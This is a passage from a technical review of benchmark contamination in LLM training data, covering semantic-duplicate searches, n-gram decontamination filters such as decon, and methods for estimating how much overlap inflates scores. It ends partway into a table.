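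The definition is broad enough that two tasks can count as duplicates even if they share hardly any wording. One MBPP task asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and 1s in any stretch of a binary string. Its duplicate asks for the largest sum of any stretch of a list of numbers. Replacing each 0 with 1 and each 1 with −1 turns the first task into the second.

A duplicate doesn't always come with a good answer. For one CodeForces problem about splitting strings, the program in the training data tries every possible substring, which would be far too slow for the 200,000 letters the problem allows.

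#### How far to trust the judge

The team labelled 190 pairs by hand to validate the first judge. The judge recognised at least 96% of the pairs that posed the same task. When a harder training task included the test task, the judge missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs and 16.5% of the MBPP pairs. It wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the non-duplicate pairs.

Spiesberger and colleagues call their results lower bounds, because the judge missed real duplicates and they embedded only a small part of the pre-training data. However, false positives push the other way, and they add up when a judge sees 100 candidates for each item. For MBPP, the judge accepted 4.5% of unrelated pairs. If an item had no duplicates at all and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false hit among 100 candidates would be

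1 − 0.955^100 ≈ 99%

The check by Gemini 3 Pro should have removed many of these errors, but the published error rates are for the first judge. This probably matters little for MBPP, because the team estimates that 40% of the most similar 0.1% of texts are real duplicates, far more than errors would produce.

The CodeForces result, which rests on 1,150 confirmed pairs, is less secure. With 468 problems, five datasets and 100 candidates from each, the judge may have checked 234,000 pairs. If it wrongly confirmed one in every 1,000 of them, those errors would make up about a fifth of the confirmed pairs. A validation set with 23 pairs in each category is too small to measure errors that rare.

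#### Standard filters

The team also ran published decontamination methods on the confirmed pairs. The table shows the percentage of pairs that each method would have removed.

| Method | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's 50-character strings | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3's 13-word runs | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| The Olmo 3 filter | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Anthropic's filter for Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.78% | 0.04% |
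| All methods tested, combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

These percentages partly reflect where the pairs came from. The Olmo team had already filtered some of the data, which would have removed copies that such filters can catch. Even so, 99% of the MBPP pairs would get past all of the methods combined, so removing semantic duplicates requires a different kind of tool.

### Exact copies of ZebraLogic

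The search also found word-for-word copies of test items from ZebraLogic, a set of 1,000 logic puzzles in which the solver uses clues to work out which features belong together. Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data contained such copies of at least 49.5% of the test items, and of at least 70% of the puzzles with a grid of 4 by 4 or larger.

The Olmo developers had reported ZebraLogic scores for the model after each stage of post-training. The score rose from 18% to 28.4% after preference training, in whose data Spiesberger and colleagues found no copies, and then to 32.9% after reinforcement learning. The team attributes the last 4.5 points mainly to the leaked puzzles. The Olmo developers have since fixed the error.

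Finding these copies didn't require embeddings, since an exact search of the post-training data would have worked.

### Why the two searches differ so much

SoftMatcha 2 added 1.4% to the items that an exact search had found, while Spiesberger and colleagues, using an embedding search, found duplicates for 76% of one benchmark and 100% of another. The results differ mainly because SoftMatcha 2 searches for similar wording, while the embedding search finds text that poses the same task.

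For the Harle Bridge question, SoftMatcha 2 finds versions with a few substituted words, and an embedding search can also find the viaduct question. Under Spiesberger and colleagues' definition, even "Nine people were on a bus and two got off. How many were left?" might count, because answering it takes the same subtraction.

To see which kinds of duplicate they had found, the team had a language model sort 2,350 of the confirmed pairs.

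| Relation of the training text to the test item | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly word for word | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| Reworded in the same language | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| In another human or programming language | 1.9% | 8.9% |
| A more general task that includes the test item | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| The opposite task, with the same logic | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| A different problem with the same algorithm | 63.2% | 42.9% |

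Only 27% of the CodeForces pairs and 30% of the MBPP pairs are copies, rewordings or translations. A search for similar wording could find some of these, but hardly any of the other pairs.

Differences in benchmarks and corpora widen the gap. Thousands of people have written a function for the volume of a sphere, one of the MBPP tasks, so a duplicate is almost inevitable. Yoneda and colleagues mostly tested questions on school and university subjects. They searched only educational web pages, while Olmo 3's post-training data is full of exercises with solutions.

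The two studies also count differently. SoftMatcha 2 counts an item only if most of its windows have matches, whereas the embedding study needs just one accepted text out of several hundred. The embedding study found no duplicates for MuSR, a set of long murder mysteries generated from logic trees, so its method doesn't find duplicates for every benchmark.

### What an embedding search costs

Embedding the 260 GB took about two days on eight H100 GPUs, or 384 GPU-hours. At that rate, the 83 TB in infini-gram mini's indexes would take

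83,000 GB / 260 GB × 384 ≈ 120,000 GPU-hours

That is about five days on 1,000 GPUs. A large AI company could afford it, but most outside researchers could not. Embedding all of Olmo 3's pre-training data would take about 35,000 GPU-hours.

Embeddings also take up a lot of storage. Spiesberger and colleagues split their data into about 350 million texts. If each embedding consists of 4,096 two-byte numbers, a common size for such models, the embeddings take up 2.9 TB, or 11 times as much space as the text. At that ratio, embeddings for 83 TB of text would take up more than 900 TB. A smaller embedding model would need less computation and storage but might miss more duplicates.

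With a fixed number of candidates per test item, the amount of judging grows with the number of test items but not with the size of the corpus. With 100 candidates from each of five datasets, MBPP's 257 test items require about 128,500 judgments. Once the embeddings exist, checking a new benchmark requires only a new comparison and more judging.

All of these checks take little compute on a small dataset. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes checking 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 evaluation items, only about 5 million possible pairs, with exact matching, a search for near-duplicates and an assessment of meaning. Exercises with answers are also concentrated in post-training data, so it makes sense to start there when money is short.

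### Training on duplicates

Finding a duplicate doesn't show that it raised a score. To test whether duplicates raise scores, Spiesberger and colleagues split three benchmarks in half and trained Olmo 3 on either exact copies or semantic duplicates of one half. Claude Opus 4.5 supplied worked solutions. They then tested the model on both halves and, as a control, on a related benchmark. The semantic duplicates were synthetic, and the ranges in the table cover different ways of making them.

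| Benchmark | Training data | Half with duplicates | Other half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | None | 66.0% | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| MuSR | Exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| MuSR | Semantic duplicates | 85.7–87.5% | 86.0–87.9% | 28.3–29.8% |
| ZebraLogic | None | 36.9% | 36.9% | 50.1% |
| ZebraLogic | Exact copies | 48.4% | 43.4% | 49.5% |
| ZebraLogic | Semantic duplicates | 28.0–39.2% | 28.4–36.8% | 49.3–50.7% |
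| MBPP | None | 46.4% | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| MBPP | Exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| MBPP | Semantic duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |

(The rows without training give one score for the whole benchmark.)

On MuSR, scores improved as much on the half without duplicates as on the other half, while the control's scores stayed flat. The team calls this shallow generalization, meaning that the model gets better at the benchmark's type of question but not at related tasks. Training on texts that had similar embeddings but were not duplicates barely changed the MuSR and MBPP scores, so a shared topic is not enough to improve them much.

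The controls are too weak to show whether the improvement was that narrow. For MuSR, the control was a set of detective stories on which Olmo 3 scores little better than random guessing, so the control might not detect a real improvement in reasoning. For ZebraLogic, it was a set of school science questions. HumanEval, the control for MBPP, is the most similar to its benchmark, and the score on it rose by nearly 12 points, which looks more like a general gain in programming skill.

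The worked solutions may also explain part of the gain on MuSR. Claude Opus 4.5 scores 91.6% on it, and Olmo 3 could have learned Claude's way of reasoning about such mysteries from them. When a weaker model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote the solutions instead, the scores reached only about 82%.

#### A more realistic dose

In another experiment, the team mixed semantic duplicates of MuSR items into ordinary training data. Each run used 10,000 instruction examples, and in the contaminated runs 500 of these were duplicates, four for each of 125 items. The table gives the scores on the other 125 items after ten passes through the data.

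| Model | Clean data | With semantic duplicates | With exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

All three models scored 10 to 11 points higher when trained on data with semantic duplicates than when trained on clean data. Olmo 3 showed no difference after five passes, and about half of the later gap arose because the score of the model trained on clean data fell.

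The rate of four duplicates per 10,000 examples comes from the team's estimate for MBPP and is probably too high for a whole corpus. If every one of MBPP's 257 test items had duplicates at that rate, about one training text in ten would be a duplicate of some MBPP task, unless many texts duplicated several tasks. That share might be possible in a set of coding instructions but not in a general collection of web pages. The experiment is therefore better evidence about post-training data that contains many exercises of one type than about pre-training data.

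### Contamination or ordinary learning?

Researchers disagree about whether training on an equivalent task makes a benchmark score invalid. Yang and colleagues treat reworded test items as contamination because training on them distorts the score. Few people would accept a score if the developer had deliberately reworded the test set and trained on it, and accidental rewording has the same effect on the model. Yang and colleagues leave open whether problems that differ only in their numbers also count as contamination.

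Leech extends the argument beyond rewordings in *Estimating the effect of semantic duplicates of test data*, a funding proposal that preceded the soft contamination study. The proposal suggests that benchmark scores may be rising because the corpora have grown so much that fewer problems are unfamiliar to models. Developers and buyers often read a rising score as a sign that models can handle unfamiliar problems. At least 3 of the 15 questions in a 2025 AIME exam had close variants online when the human contestants took it. Song, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, are similarly concerned about any training text close enough in meaning to point a model to the answer.

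The best argument against treating reworded copies as contamination is that everyone learns by practice. A student who has calculated the volume of a sphere in class hasn't cheated when the same task comes up in an exam. For factual questions, it is hard to say what learning without duplicates would mean. Yang and colleagues counted a training text as a reworded MMLU item because it described a Reuben sandwich and then asked which meat is in it, but a model has to learn from some text that a Reuben contains corned beef.

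Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt defend a version of this view in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024). They write that training on task-relevant data "is not a malpractice", unlike training on the test data. Spiesberger and colleagues also acknowledge that developers may reasonably want to cover every common task in training, since a model trained on every task its users ask for is useful even if it would do poorly on new ones.

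Legitimate training on a benchmark's task can still make comparisons between models misleading. In *Training on the Test Task*, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues argue that one family of models may seem better than another only because its developers included more task data. They propose training every model on the same task data before testing it. This evens out the models' preparation without anyone having to find the duplicates, but it requires the ability to train all the models.

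Much of the disagreement is about what the score is meant to show. Thousands of functions similar to the test items in a model's training data don't undermine the claim that it can write routine Python functions, but they do undermine the claim that it can work out methods it has never seen. A copy of the test item with its answer is a problem for either claim.

A single rate for all semantic duplicates is therefore hard to use, so it helps if researchers report each kind separately. A reader who regards practising the same algorithm as ordinary learning can then disregard 63% of the CodeForces pairs and still count the 15% that repeat the benchmark almost word for word.

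## Removing overlap before training

Developers who find benchmark items in their corpus can delete them before training. They usually index the benchmarks and scan the corpus for matches. A looser match rule catches more altered copies but also removes more good training text.

### How decon works

The Allen Institute for AI built its filter, decon, for Olmo 3. Ettinger and colleagues describe it in detail:

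1. The program splits each benchmark item into a question and, if the item has them, an answer and a passage.
2. It builds an index that lists which items contain each n-gram.
3. It reads the training documents and looks up n-grams at regular intervals. Most are not in any benchmark, and the program moves on.
4. When an n-gram is in the index, the program notes which items contain it and checks the text on both sides, one token at a time. An item drops out after 11 n-grams that don't match, so one changed or missing word doesn't end the search. The program stops when no items are left or the document ends.
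5. It calculates how much of each item's question it has found. If this is enough, it looks for the answer and the passage nearby and combines the results into one score.
6. It flags the document if the score reaches a threshold.

Some n-grams, such as "which of the following is", occur so often that a hit means little. The program skips step 4 for these and moves forward one token at a time until it reaches a rarer n-gram from the index or one that isn't in the index.

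The question score also gives common phrases less weight:

overlap = (total weight of the question's n-grams found in the document) / (total weight of all the question's n-grams)

Rare n-grams have higher weights, so "arches did Harle Bridge have" would count for much more than "which of the following is". The program calculates the weights while it builds the index, so they presumably reflect how rare an n-gram is in the benchmarks rather than on the web.

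Short questions have to match more closely than long ones, because they are more likely to match by coincidence. The formula in the paper has the opposite effect, since it leaves the score unchanged for texts of up to 20 tokens and reduces it by up to 20% for longer ones. The formula was probably meant to apply to the required score, which would then fall from 1 for short texts to 0.8 for texts of 50 tokens or more. The setting's name, "perfect_match_decay_start", supports this reading.

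If an item has all three parts, the question makes up 70% of the combined score, the answer 20% and the passage 10%. The passage counts least because it often comes from a reference work that may be in the corpus anyway. If the question is short, some of its weight moves to the other parts. A question with ten different n-grams, for example, keeps three quarters of its usual weight.

#### An example run

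The project page for allenai's *Decon* shows a run on 30 GB of web text. The program built its index in 39 seconds and scanned 5,162,084 documents in just under three minutes. It found 7,699 matches in 1,851 documents, or 0.036% of those scanned. SciQ, a set of science exam questions, accounted for 652 of the documents and MMLU for 278. At the same speed, one machine could scan the 16.7 TB of DCLM-baseline in about 27 hours.

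One flagged document contains a word-for-word copy of a physics question about a lens with a silvered face. The extract on the project page ends after the second answer option and doesn't include the correct answer, a concave mirror with a focal length of 10 cm. According to Ettinger and colleagues, if an item has an answer, the program requires it to appear near the question. The program presumably accepted the wrong option "concave f 20 cm" because it shares most of its words with the correct answer.

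New users should check which benchmarks the index covers, because the program comes with only three (GSM8K, MMLU and AGIEval, a collection of exam questions) and users have to download or prepare the others. If a first run finds nothing, the corpus may still contain questions from SciQ, which is not one of the three.

### What the first version missed

Olmo 3's developers had to correct the filter several times. The first version failed to remove SQuAD v2 because of an error in preparing the data. It also handled DROP incorrectly because DROP pairs short questions with long passages, so the team began scoring questions, answers and passages separately. For multiple-choice benchmarks, they began matching the full text of the answer rather than its label, since a label such as "B" appears almost everywhere.

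These errors affected whole benchmarks, so reading a few of the removed documents might not have revealed them. Planting a known item from each benchmark in the data would have been a better test.

The team applied the filter only to the mid-training data and the long-context data, which the model trains on last to learn to handle long documents. They cite research suggesting that models memorise most strongly near the end of training. The two stages also draw on the same sources. Together they supply only about 3% of the tokens used to train the base models, and the team did not filter the web pages in the pre-training mix this way.

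For these stages, the team removed training data that matched any split of the benchmarks in its evaluation suite, including the training splits, because it also used some of those for scoring. For DROP alone, it removed more than 60,000 training examples from Flan and other sources.

### What removal did to Olmo 3's scores

To measure the effect, Ettinger and colleagues ran mid-training twice on 100 billion tokens, once with the filtered data and once with the unfiltered versions. The results varied by benchmark:

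- Scores on DROP, SQuAD and Minerva, a set of competition maths problems, were substantially lower with the filtered data.
- Scores on a set of LeetCode programming problems were close to zero in both runs.
- Scores on a multiple-choice version of SQuAD were close to the maximum in both runs.
- Scores on GSM8K were higher with the filtered data, even though the unfiltered data contained the complete benchmark.

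Marin, another open model, had shown the same result for GSM8K. Its developers explained that the leaked copies were in a different format from the one used in the test.

The DROP score may be lower after filtering because the model trained on unfiltered data had memorised test items, or because it had learned the task from the training examples, which is normally legitimate. The team removed both kinds of item together, so the comparison can't separate these effects. A third run that removed only the test and validation items would have helped to distinguish them.

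The team tested several candidate data mixes during development. The average score rose from 50.7 in the third round to 53.1 in the fifth, even though the team started filtering out overlap between those rounds. They think the real improvement was larger, because overlap may have inflated the earlier scores.

### A stricter setting and more synthetic data

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence on six open models, describes how another team used decon. The team made matching stricter by using 8-token n-grams for questions instead of the default 5, and removed documents that scored at least 0.85.

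The longer n-grams make the filter more sensitive to small edits. Suppose a page has the Harle Bridge question with "following" in place of "after". If each word is one token, four of the question's nine 5-grams still match, but only one of its six 8-grams does. Both settings would miss this page.

Longer questions can still reach 0.85 after such a change. If all n-grams have equal weight and only the question counts, a question with one changed word in the middle needs at least 38 tokens with 5-grams and at least 61 with 8-grams.

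The team scanned its data for 208 benchmarks and parts of benchmarks, but removed matches only for the 18 benchmarks on which it reports results, which account for 27 of those entries. This reduces the effect of test data on the published scores, but anyone who tests a K2-Horizon model on another benchmark can't assume that its items were removed from the training data. For GSM8K and ARC, the team counted matches only with the test split, so it kept the training examples that Olmo 3's developers would have deleted.

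By the time the team compiled its figures, it had removed 88,625 documents containing 197,149 matches. MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, made up 84.6% of the matches. The filter found no matches for AIME 2025 or GPQA Diamond, the most difficult part of GPQA.

About 10 trillion tokens of the pre-training data are synthetic, so altered copies of test items are a particular concern. For example, the team used a language model to turn solutions to maths problems into 1.5 trillion tokens of dialogue, including debates, interviews and conversations between students. If any of the original problems came from a benchmark, the dialogue could contain reworded versions of them. The team acknowledges that its filter can't find paraphrased or translated items.

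About 172,000 of the matches the filter removed scored 0.95 or higher, so they were nearly exact copies. This could mean that altered copies are rare or that the filter misses most of them, so the figure is weak evidence of how common they are.

### When the training data resemble the benchmark

Software benchmarks are harder to separate from ordinary training data. A SWE-bench task consists of a reported fault in a public code project and the change that fixed it. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a mid-training mix for the larger of the two models in which 41% of the tokens are GitHub issues with the project's code and the accepted fix. Models can learn to repair software from such data, but the data have the same form as the benchmark tasks and also come from GitHub.

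NVIDIA decontaminated every source in this mix against SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, which tests work on a computer's command line. In NVIDIA's standard test setup, mid-training changed the scores on three versions of SWE-bench by less than a point. The clearest gain was on DeepSWE, a benchmark of longer software tasks, where the share solved rose from 6.4% to 10.4%. That gain is harder to interpret than the SWE-bench scores because the description of the mix doesn't list DeepSWE among the benchmarks checked for overlap.

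### Translated and multilingual data

Checking for test questions is easiest before a corpus is translated. In *MultiSynt/MT*, Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (2026) present a corpus made by translating about 155 million English web documents into 36 languages. They compared the English originals with 32 benchmarks, using n-grams of 8 to 13 tokens and ignoring matches that occurred ten or more times in the corpus.

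The check flagged 34,969 documents. The paper gives this as 0.0002% of the source, but the correct figure is about 0.02%. The authors probably forgot to multiply the fraction by 100.

Two thirds of the flagged documents matched BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages. The program indexed each question together with its passage, as in the test format, so many of these documents may contain the passage but not the question.

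The team did not remove the flagged documents from the released corpus because it considered the risk low. To support this, it trained two small English models on 100 billion tokens each, one with the flagged documents and one without. Their scores on five benchmarks stayed close throughout training.

This experiment was unlikely to find an effect because BoolQ was not among the five benchmarks, and the check had flagged only two documents for PIQA and one for OpenbookQA. HellaSwag had the most flagged documents, 3,034. The experiment also didn't test whether translated copies raise scores on translated benchmarks, which is the main concern for users of the corpus. Each translation keeps the identifier of its English source, so users can repeat the check on the English text and delete the matching documents in all 36 languages.

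Filtering multilingual data directly can cause the opposite problem, removing examples that contain no test data. In *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners*, the report on Apertus 1.5, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) filtered the instruction examples used after pre-training. The filter removed 2.94% of the 6.1 million examples overall, but 17.41% of one multilingual set (60,367 of 346,751), which accounted for about a third of all removals. The team attributes this high rate mainly to false positives, which it says are common in multilingual data.

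The filter removed nothing from the sets in Romansh, Swiss German and African languages, perhaps only because the benchmarks contain little or no text in those languages. It also removed none of the 7,473 examples based on GSM8K. That benchmark's training split has exactly 7,473 examples, so the team probably searched only for test items.

A high removal rate can therefore mean that a source contains many test items or that the rule doesn't suit the data. Reading a sample of removed examples from each source and language shows which explanation is right. The effort is small compared with the loss of a sixth of a dataset, especially in languages with little training data.

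### Two ways to calculate a rate

Developers usually report removals as a share of the training data. In *K2-Horizon*, the highest rate for any dataset is 0.026% of documents. Such figures sound reassuring, but they don't show how much of a benchmark was in the data. That requires a different denominator:

share of documents removed = flagged documents / all documents in the corpus

share of items matched = benchmark items with at least one match / all items in the benchmark

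The percentage of training documents that contain test questions can be very different from the percentage of test questions that appear in the training data. If just one of the 155 million documents behind MultiSynt/MT contained all 1,319 GSM8K test questions, the first figure would be 0.0000006% and the second would be 100%. Developers can use the first to see how much training data the filter removes, but they need the second to judge a benchmark score.

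Readers often can't calculate the second rate from the first, even with detailed figures. The K2-Horizon team lists the matches and removed documents for each benchmark, counting one match for each pair of a document and an item. GSM8K has 5,218 matches in 966 documents, an average of 5.4 per document, so at least one document must contain six or more different questions. The number of different questions across all 966 documents could be as low as six, each recurring in hundreds of documents, or as high as the full test set.

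| Benchmark | Matches | Documents removed | Fewest items that could explain the matches | Items in the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 5,218 | 966 | 6 | 1,319 |
| MATH-500 | 1,619 | 1,462 | 2 | 500 |
| HumanEval+ | 353 | 341 | 2 | 164 |

The filter has to identify the item to count a match, so a developer could publish the number of different items matched without running another search.

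### What a list of removed documents proves

A list of removed documents, with the test item that each one matched, is good evidence that the overlap existed. It also gives other developers a reason to check their own copies, because many of them train on the same public datasets. For example, Olmo 3 and K2-Horizon both include generated question-answer pairs from Nemotron-CC, a web corpus from NVIDIA, and MultiSynt/MT is a translation of web pages from the same corpus.

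The list doesn't prove that the remaining data are clean. Filters of this kind miss most semantic duplicates, for example. The list also doesn't show that the developer trained on the cleaned files. The K2-Horizon team was still removing documents from two datasets when it compiled its figures, so a reader would need the final version of those files to confirm the result.

Filtering also cannot check for benchmarks published later. A corpus may already contain the older web pages from which a new benchmark takes its questions, and the list from an earlier filtering run would not show this overlap.

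The only remedy is another search. The K2-Horizon team has released 21.6 TB of training data, which one machine could scan in about 35 hours at the speed of the decon example. An investigator would have to separately obtain the public and multilingual sources that the team used but doesn't redistribute. If a model's training data is private, only its developer can run the new search. The search can identify the affected questions, but it can't undo the model's training on any matching documents.

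## Judging whether overlap raised a score

A model can train on a benchmark question and its answer without scoring any higher. It may have been able to answer the question anyway, or one copy among trillions of tokens may have had no lasting effect. Overlap inflates a score only if the model would have scored lower without it. The direct test is to retrain the model without the overlapping text, but this costs too much for a large model, so developers usually estimate the effect from the existing model's scores.

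### Comparing clean and matched items

The usual method divides the benchmark into items that match the training data and clean items that don't. Singh and colleagues call the result the estimated performance gain:

gain = score on the whole benchmark − score on the clean items

Suppose 200 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions match text in the corpus. The model answers 80% of those correctly and 60% of the other 800, so its overall score is 64%. The estimated gain from overlap is 4 points, the difference between the overall score and the score on the 800 unmatched questions.

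To check whether a gain could be chance, Singh and colleagues divide it by a standard error:

z = gain / (σ / √*N*)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the results on the whole benchmark and *N* is the number of clean items. In the example, σ is 0.48 and z is about 2.4, just above the common cutoff of 2.

This formula can miss an effect limited to a few questions. If only 20 questions matched and the model answered all of them correctly, the gain would be 0.8 points and z would be only 0.5. Comparing those 20 questions directly with the other 980 would give a z of about 3.6.

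A more serious problem is that matched items may be easier or harder for reasons unrelated to the overlap. Popular topics appear on many web pages, so questions about them are more likely to match and easier to answer from general knowledge. Much-discussed competition problems, however, may be harder than average. The table shows how much the overlap added to the score in the example, depending on how the model would have done on the matched questions without it.

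| Score on matched questions without the overlap | Estimated gain | Real inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 points | 0 points |
| 75% | 4 points | 1 point |
| 60% | 4 points | 4 points |
| 50% | 4 points | 6 points |

There is some evidence that models score higher when their training data is worded like the benchmark, even without leaked items. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 3.36 billion parameters on different corpora. Models scored higher on a benchmark if their corpus used words at similar rates to the benchmark. This held even for SWAG, SocialIQA and LAMBADA, where at most 0.01% of items shared a 13-word run with samples of the three main corpora. The study compared whole corpora rather than single items, but a similar effect could make matched items look contaminated.

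### Llama 3's estimated gains

Meta used this method for Llama 3 and published estimates for models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The table shows ten of the benchmarks, with gains in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Items counted as contaminated | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | 95% | 26.0 | 36.0 | 41.0 |
| AGIEval | 98% | 8.5 | 19.9 | 16.3 |
| HellaSwag | 85% | 14.8 | 14.8 | 14.3 |
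| PIQA | 55% | 8.5 | 7.9 | 8.1 |
| OpenbookQA | 21% | 3.0 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| QuAC | 99% | 2.4 | 11.0 | 6.4 |
| Natural Questions | 52% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| GSM8K | 41% | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| WorldSense | 73% | −3.1 | −0.4 | 3.9 |
| WinoGrande | 6% | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.2 |

The largest gains are among the least reliable because they are calculated from very few clean items. The 405B model scored 85.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, so a gain of 41 points implies a score of about 45% on the clean 5% of items. The 70B model's figures imply almost the same score on those items. BIG-Bench Hard combines many kinds of task, and the clean items may come mostly from a few hard ones. The 45% is therefore not a reliable estimate of how the 405B model would score on a fresh version of the benchmark.

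Evaluators usually score HellaSwag and PIQA by calculating the probability a model assigns to each possible answer and counting the most probable one as the model's choice. Singh and colleagues suggest that if a phrase from the correct answer occurs anywhere in the corpus, even on an unrelated page, the model could assign that answer a higher probability. Part of the gain may therefore come from familiar wording rather than leaked questions.

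Meta also chose each benchmark's threshold by looking for the largest significant gain, which pushes the estimates upwards. With 20 independent thresholds and no real effect, the chance of at least one z-score above 2 would be about 37%. Real thresholds overlap heavily, so the chance is lower, but the highest of several noisy estimates is still likely to be too high.

This choice also affects the percentage of items reported as contaminated. For SQuAD, low thresholds flagged many items but showed no gain in score, and Meta's table lists 0% contamination, although the corpus may still contain SQuAD text.

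The method gave no usable estimate for six benchmarks: MMLU, MMLU-Pro, HumanEval, MBPP, DROP and RACE. These include some of the benchmarks that developers quote most often. The first four had no usable estimate because they had too much 8-token overlap. A missing estimate means the value is unknown, not zero.

### Comparing match rules by the gain they expose

Singh and colleagues developed ConTAM (Contamination Threshold Analysis Method) to compare match rules. Each rule gives every test item an overlap score, and ConTAM gradually lowers the threshold for flagging items. It plots the estimated gain against the percentage of items flagged. If the line rises, the model did better on the newly flagged items than on those still counted as clean. If it falls, the newly flagged items are probably false positives.

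They tested four rules for scoring overlap on 13 benchmarks, using four Llama 1 models (7 to 65 billion parameters) and three Pythia models (1.4 to 12 billion). When they scored each item by its longest match, they found significant gains in 54 of the 91 combinations of model and benchmark. With each of the other three rules, they found significant gains in 33 to 37 combinations. They found significant gains for GSM8K, MATH and MBPP only with the longest-match rule.

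For the largest Llama 1 model, the estimated gains were 25 points on BIG-Bench Hard, 18 on HumanEval and at least 10 on HellaSwag, MMLU and PIQA. Gains for the Pythia models were mostly 2 to 8 points. They showed no significant gain on GSM8K, MATH and MBPP, although the loosest settings flagged up to about 90% of the items. Singh and colleagues also found overlap for up to about half the items in COPA and SocialIQA (SIQA), but no measurable effect on any model.

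Larger models gained more from overlap on some benchmarks. For example, one GSM8K problem is about the wheels on "57 cars and 73 motorcycles", and the closest text in the Llama 1 corpus mentions 73 motorcycles with a different number of cars. Of the four Llama 1 models, only the 33B and 65B solved it. They may have learned from a similar problem in the corpus, but they are also better at arithmetic. On TriviaQA and HellaSwag, the smaller Llama models gained more, perhaps because the larger ones already did well on the clean items.

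ConTAM is based on the assumption that a good matching rule reveals a score gain. It therefore can't show that contamination occurred without raising scores, because it counts matches with no gain as false positives. It also can't distinguish a rule that finds leaked items from one that happens to pick out easy ones. Singh and colleagues also recommend reading the flagged items, which can show whether the matching text contains the answer.

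### The significance test for HRM-Text

*HRM-Text* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a test adapted from the Llama reports to judge whether overlap raised the scores of a 1-billion-parameter model trained on instructions and responses. They divided each benchmark into four overlapping groups by the share of an item's tokens in matching runs. They then calculated how many standard errors each group's average score was from the overall average. They counted an effect as significant only if this value, *Z*, was beyond 2 in all four groups.

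With 13-token runs, only DROP met this condition. Its overall score was 82.3.

| Group | Share of tokens matched | Items | Score | *Z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Under 20% | 5,904 | 81.1 | −2.53 |
| Not clean | 20% or more | 3,632 | 84.2 | 3.23 |
| Not dirty | Under 80% | 6,576 | 80.8 | −3.25 |
| Dirty | 80% or more | 2,960 | 85.5 | 4.85 |

The four groups give only two comparisons, because if the clean items score below average, the rest must score above it. The published values also understate the difference, because they were calculated as if each group were a separate random sample, although it is part of the benchmark whose average it is compared with. The standard correction is to divide *Z* by √(1 − *k*/*n*), where *k* is the size of the group and *n* the size of the benchmark. This gives about ±4.1 for the first two groups and ±5.8 for the other two.

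Without the correction, the test can miss large effects. If 95% of a benchmark's items were clean, the corrected *Z* would have to reach 8.9 before the clean group's published *Z* passed 2. The lack of a significant result for the other benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that their scores were not inflated.

The estimated gain on DROP is small, at 1.2 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that exposure to test items is unlikely to explain their model's scores. But the training data include Flan, one of the sources from which the Olmo 3 team removed DROP examples. Training on those examples could have raised scores on both clean and matched items, which this test would not detect.

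### Training models with and without the test items

Controlled training avoids the problem of unequal difficulty because researchers can compare results on the same items with and without exposure. Jiang and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens from the Pile. For different models, they left the corpus unchanged, added the input texts of the test items, or added those texts with the prompts and answers. The table shows averages over three runs, with one copy of each added item.

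| Benchmark and measure | Unchanged corpus | Texts added | Texts and answers added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film-review sentiment), accuracy | 48.3% | 54.9% | 51.0% |
| MMLU, accuracy | 22.9% | 23.0% | 23.1% |
| SQuAD, F1 | 9.1 | 9.8 | 11.5 |
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries, ROUGE-1 | 24.8 | 26.8 | 28.8 |

The MMLU result provides little evidence about stronger models, since random guessing would score 25%. A 774-million-parameter model also scored below that level, with 22.9% without copies of the test items in its training data and 23.9% with 60 copies of each.

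Adding more copies didn't always raise scores. On SST-2, MMLU and SQuAD, scores rose at first but began to fall at around ten copies, and some were lower with 20 copies than with none. The team notes that this pattern may not hold for other datasets and corpora.

Jiang and colleagues also used their models to test the clean-versus-matched comparison. Adding the test data raised the average overall quality score for the news summaries from about 0.59 to 0.70. The contaminated model scored 0.65 on the clean items, so the usual formula would estimate a gain of less than 0.05, under half of the real increase.

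The comparison failed because the "clean" items were also in the training data. The overlap percentages are the same for both models, so the team apparently calculated them from the original corpus, before adding the test data. A developer whose match rule misses a complete copy of a benchmark would get a similar result.

### How models forget test items

Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) built a stronger comparison in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* They pooled questions from seven benchmarks and divided them into groups with the same mix of benchmarks. They kept one group of 10,000 questions out of the training data and added the others between 4 and 144 times. They also removed near-duplicates so that training on one question wouldn't reveal the answer to another.

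The first set of models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, the amount recommended by the Chinchilla scaling laws for getting the most out of a fixed computing budget. The table shows their accuracy in per cent. (The paper gives the third level of repetition as 32 in some places and 36 in others.)

| Parameters | Not in the training data | 4 copies | 12 copies | 32 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
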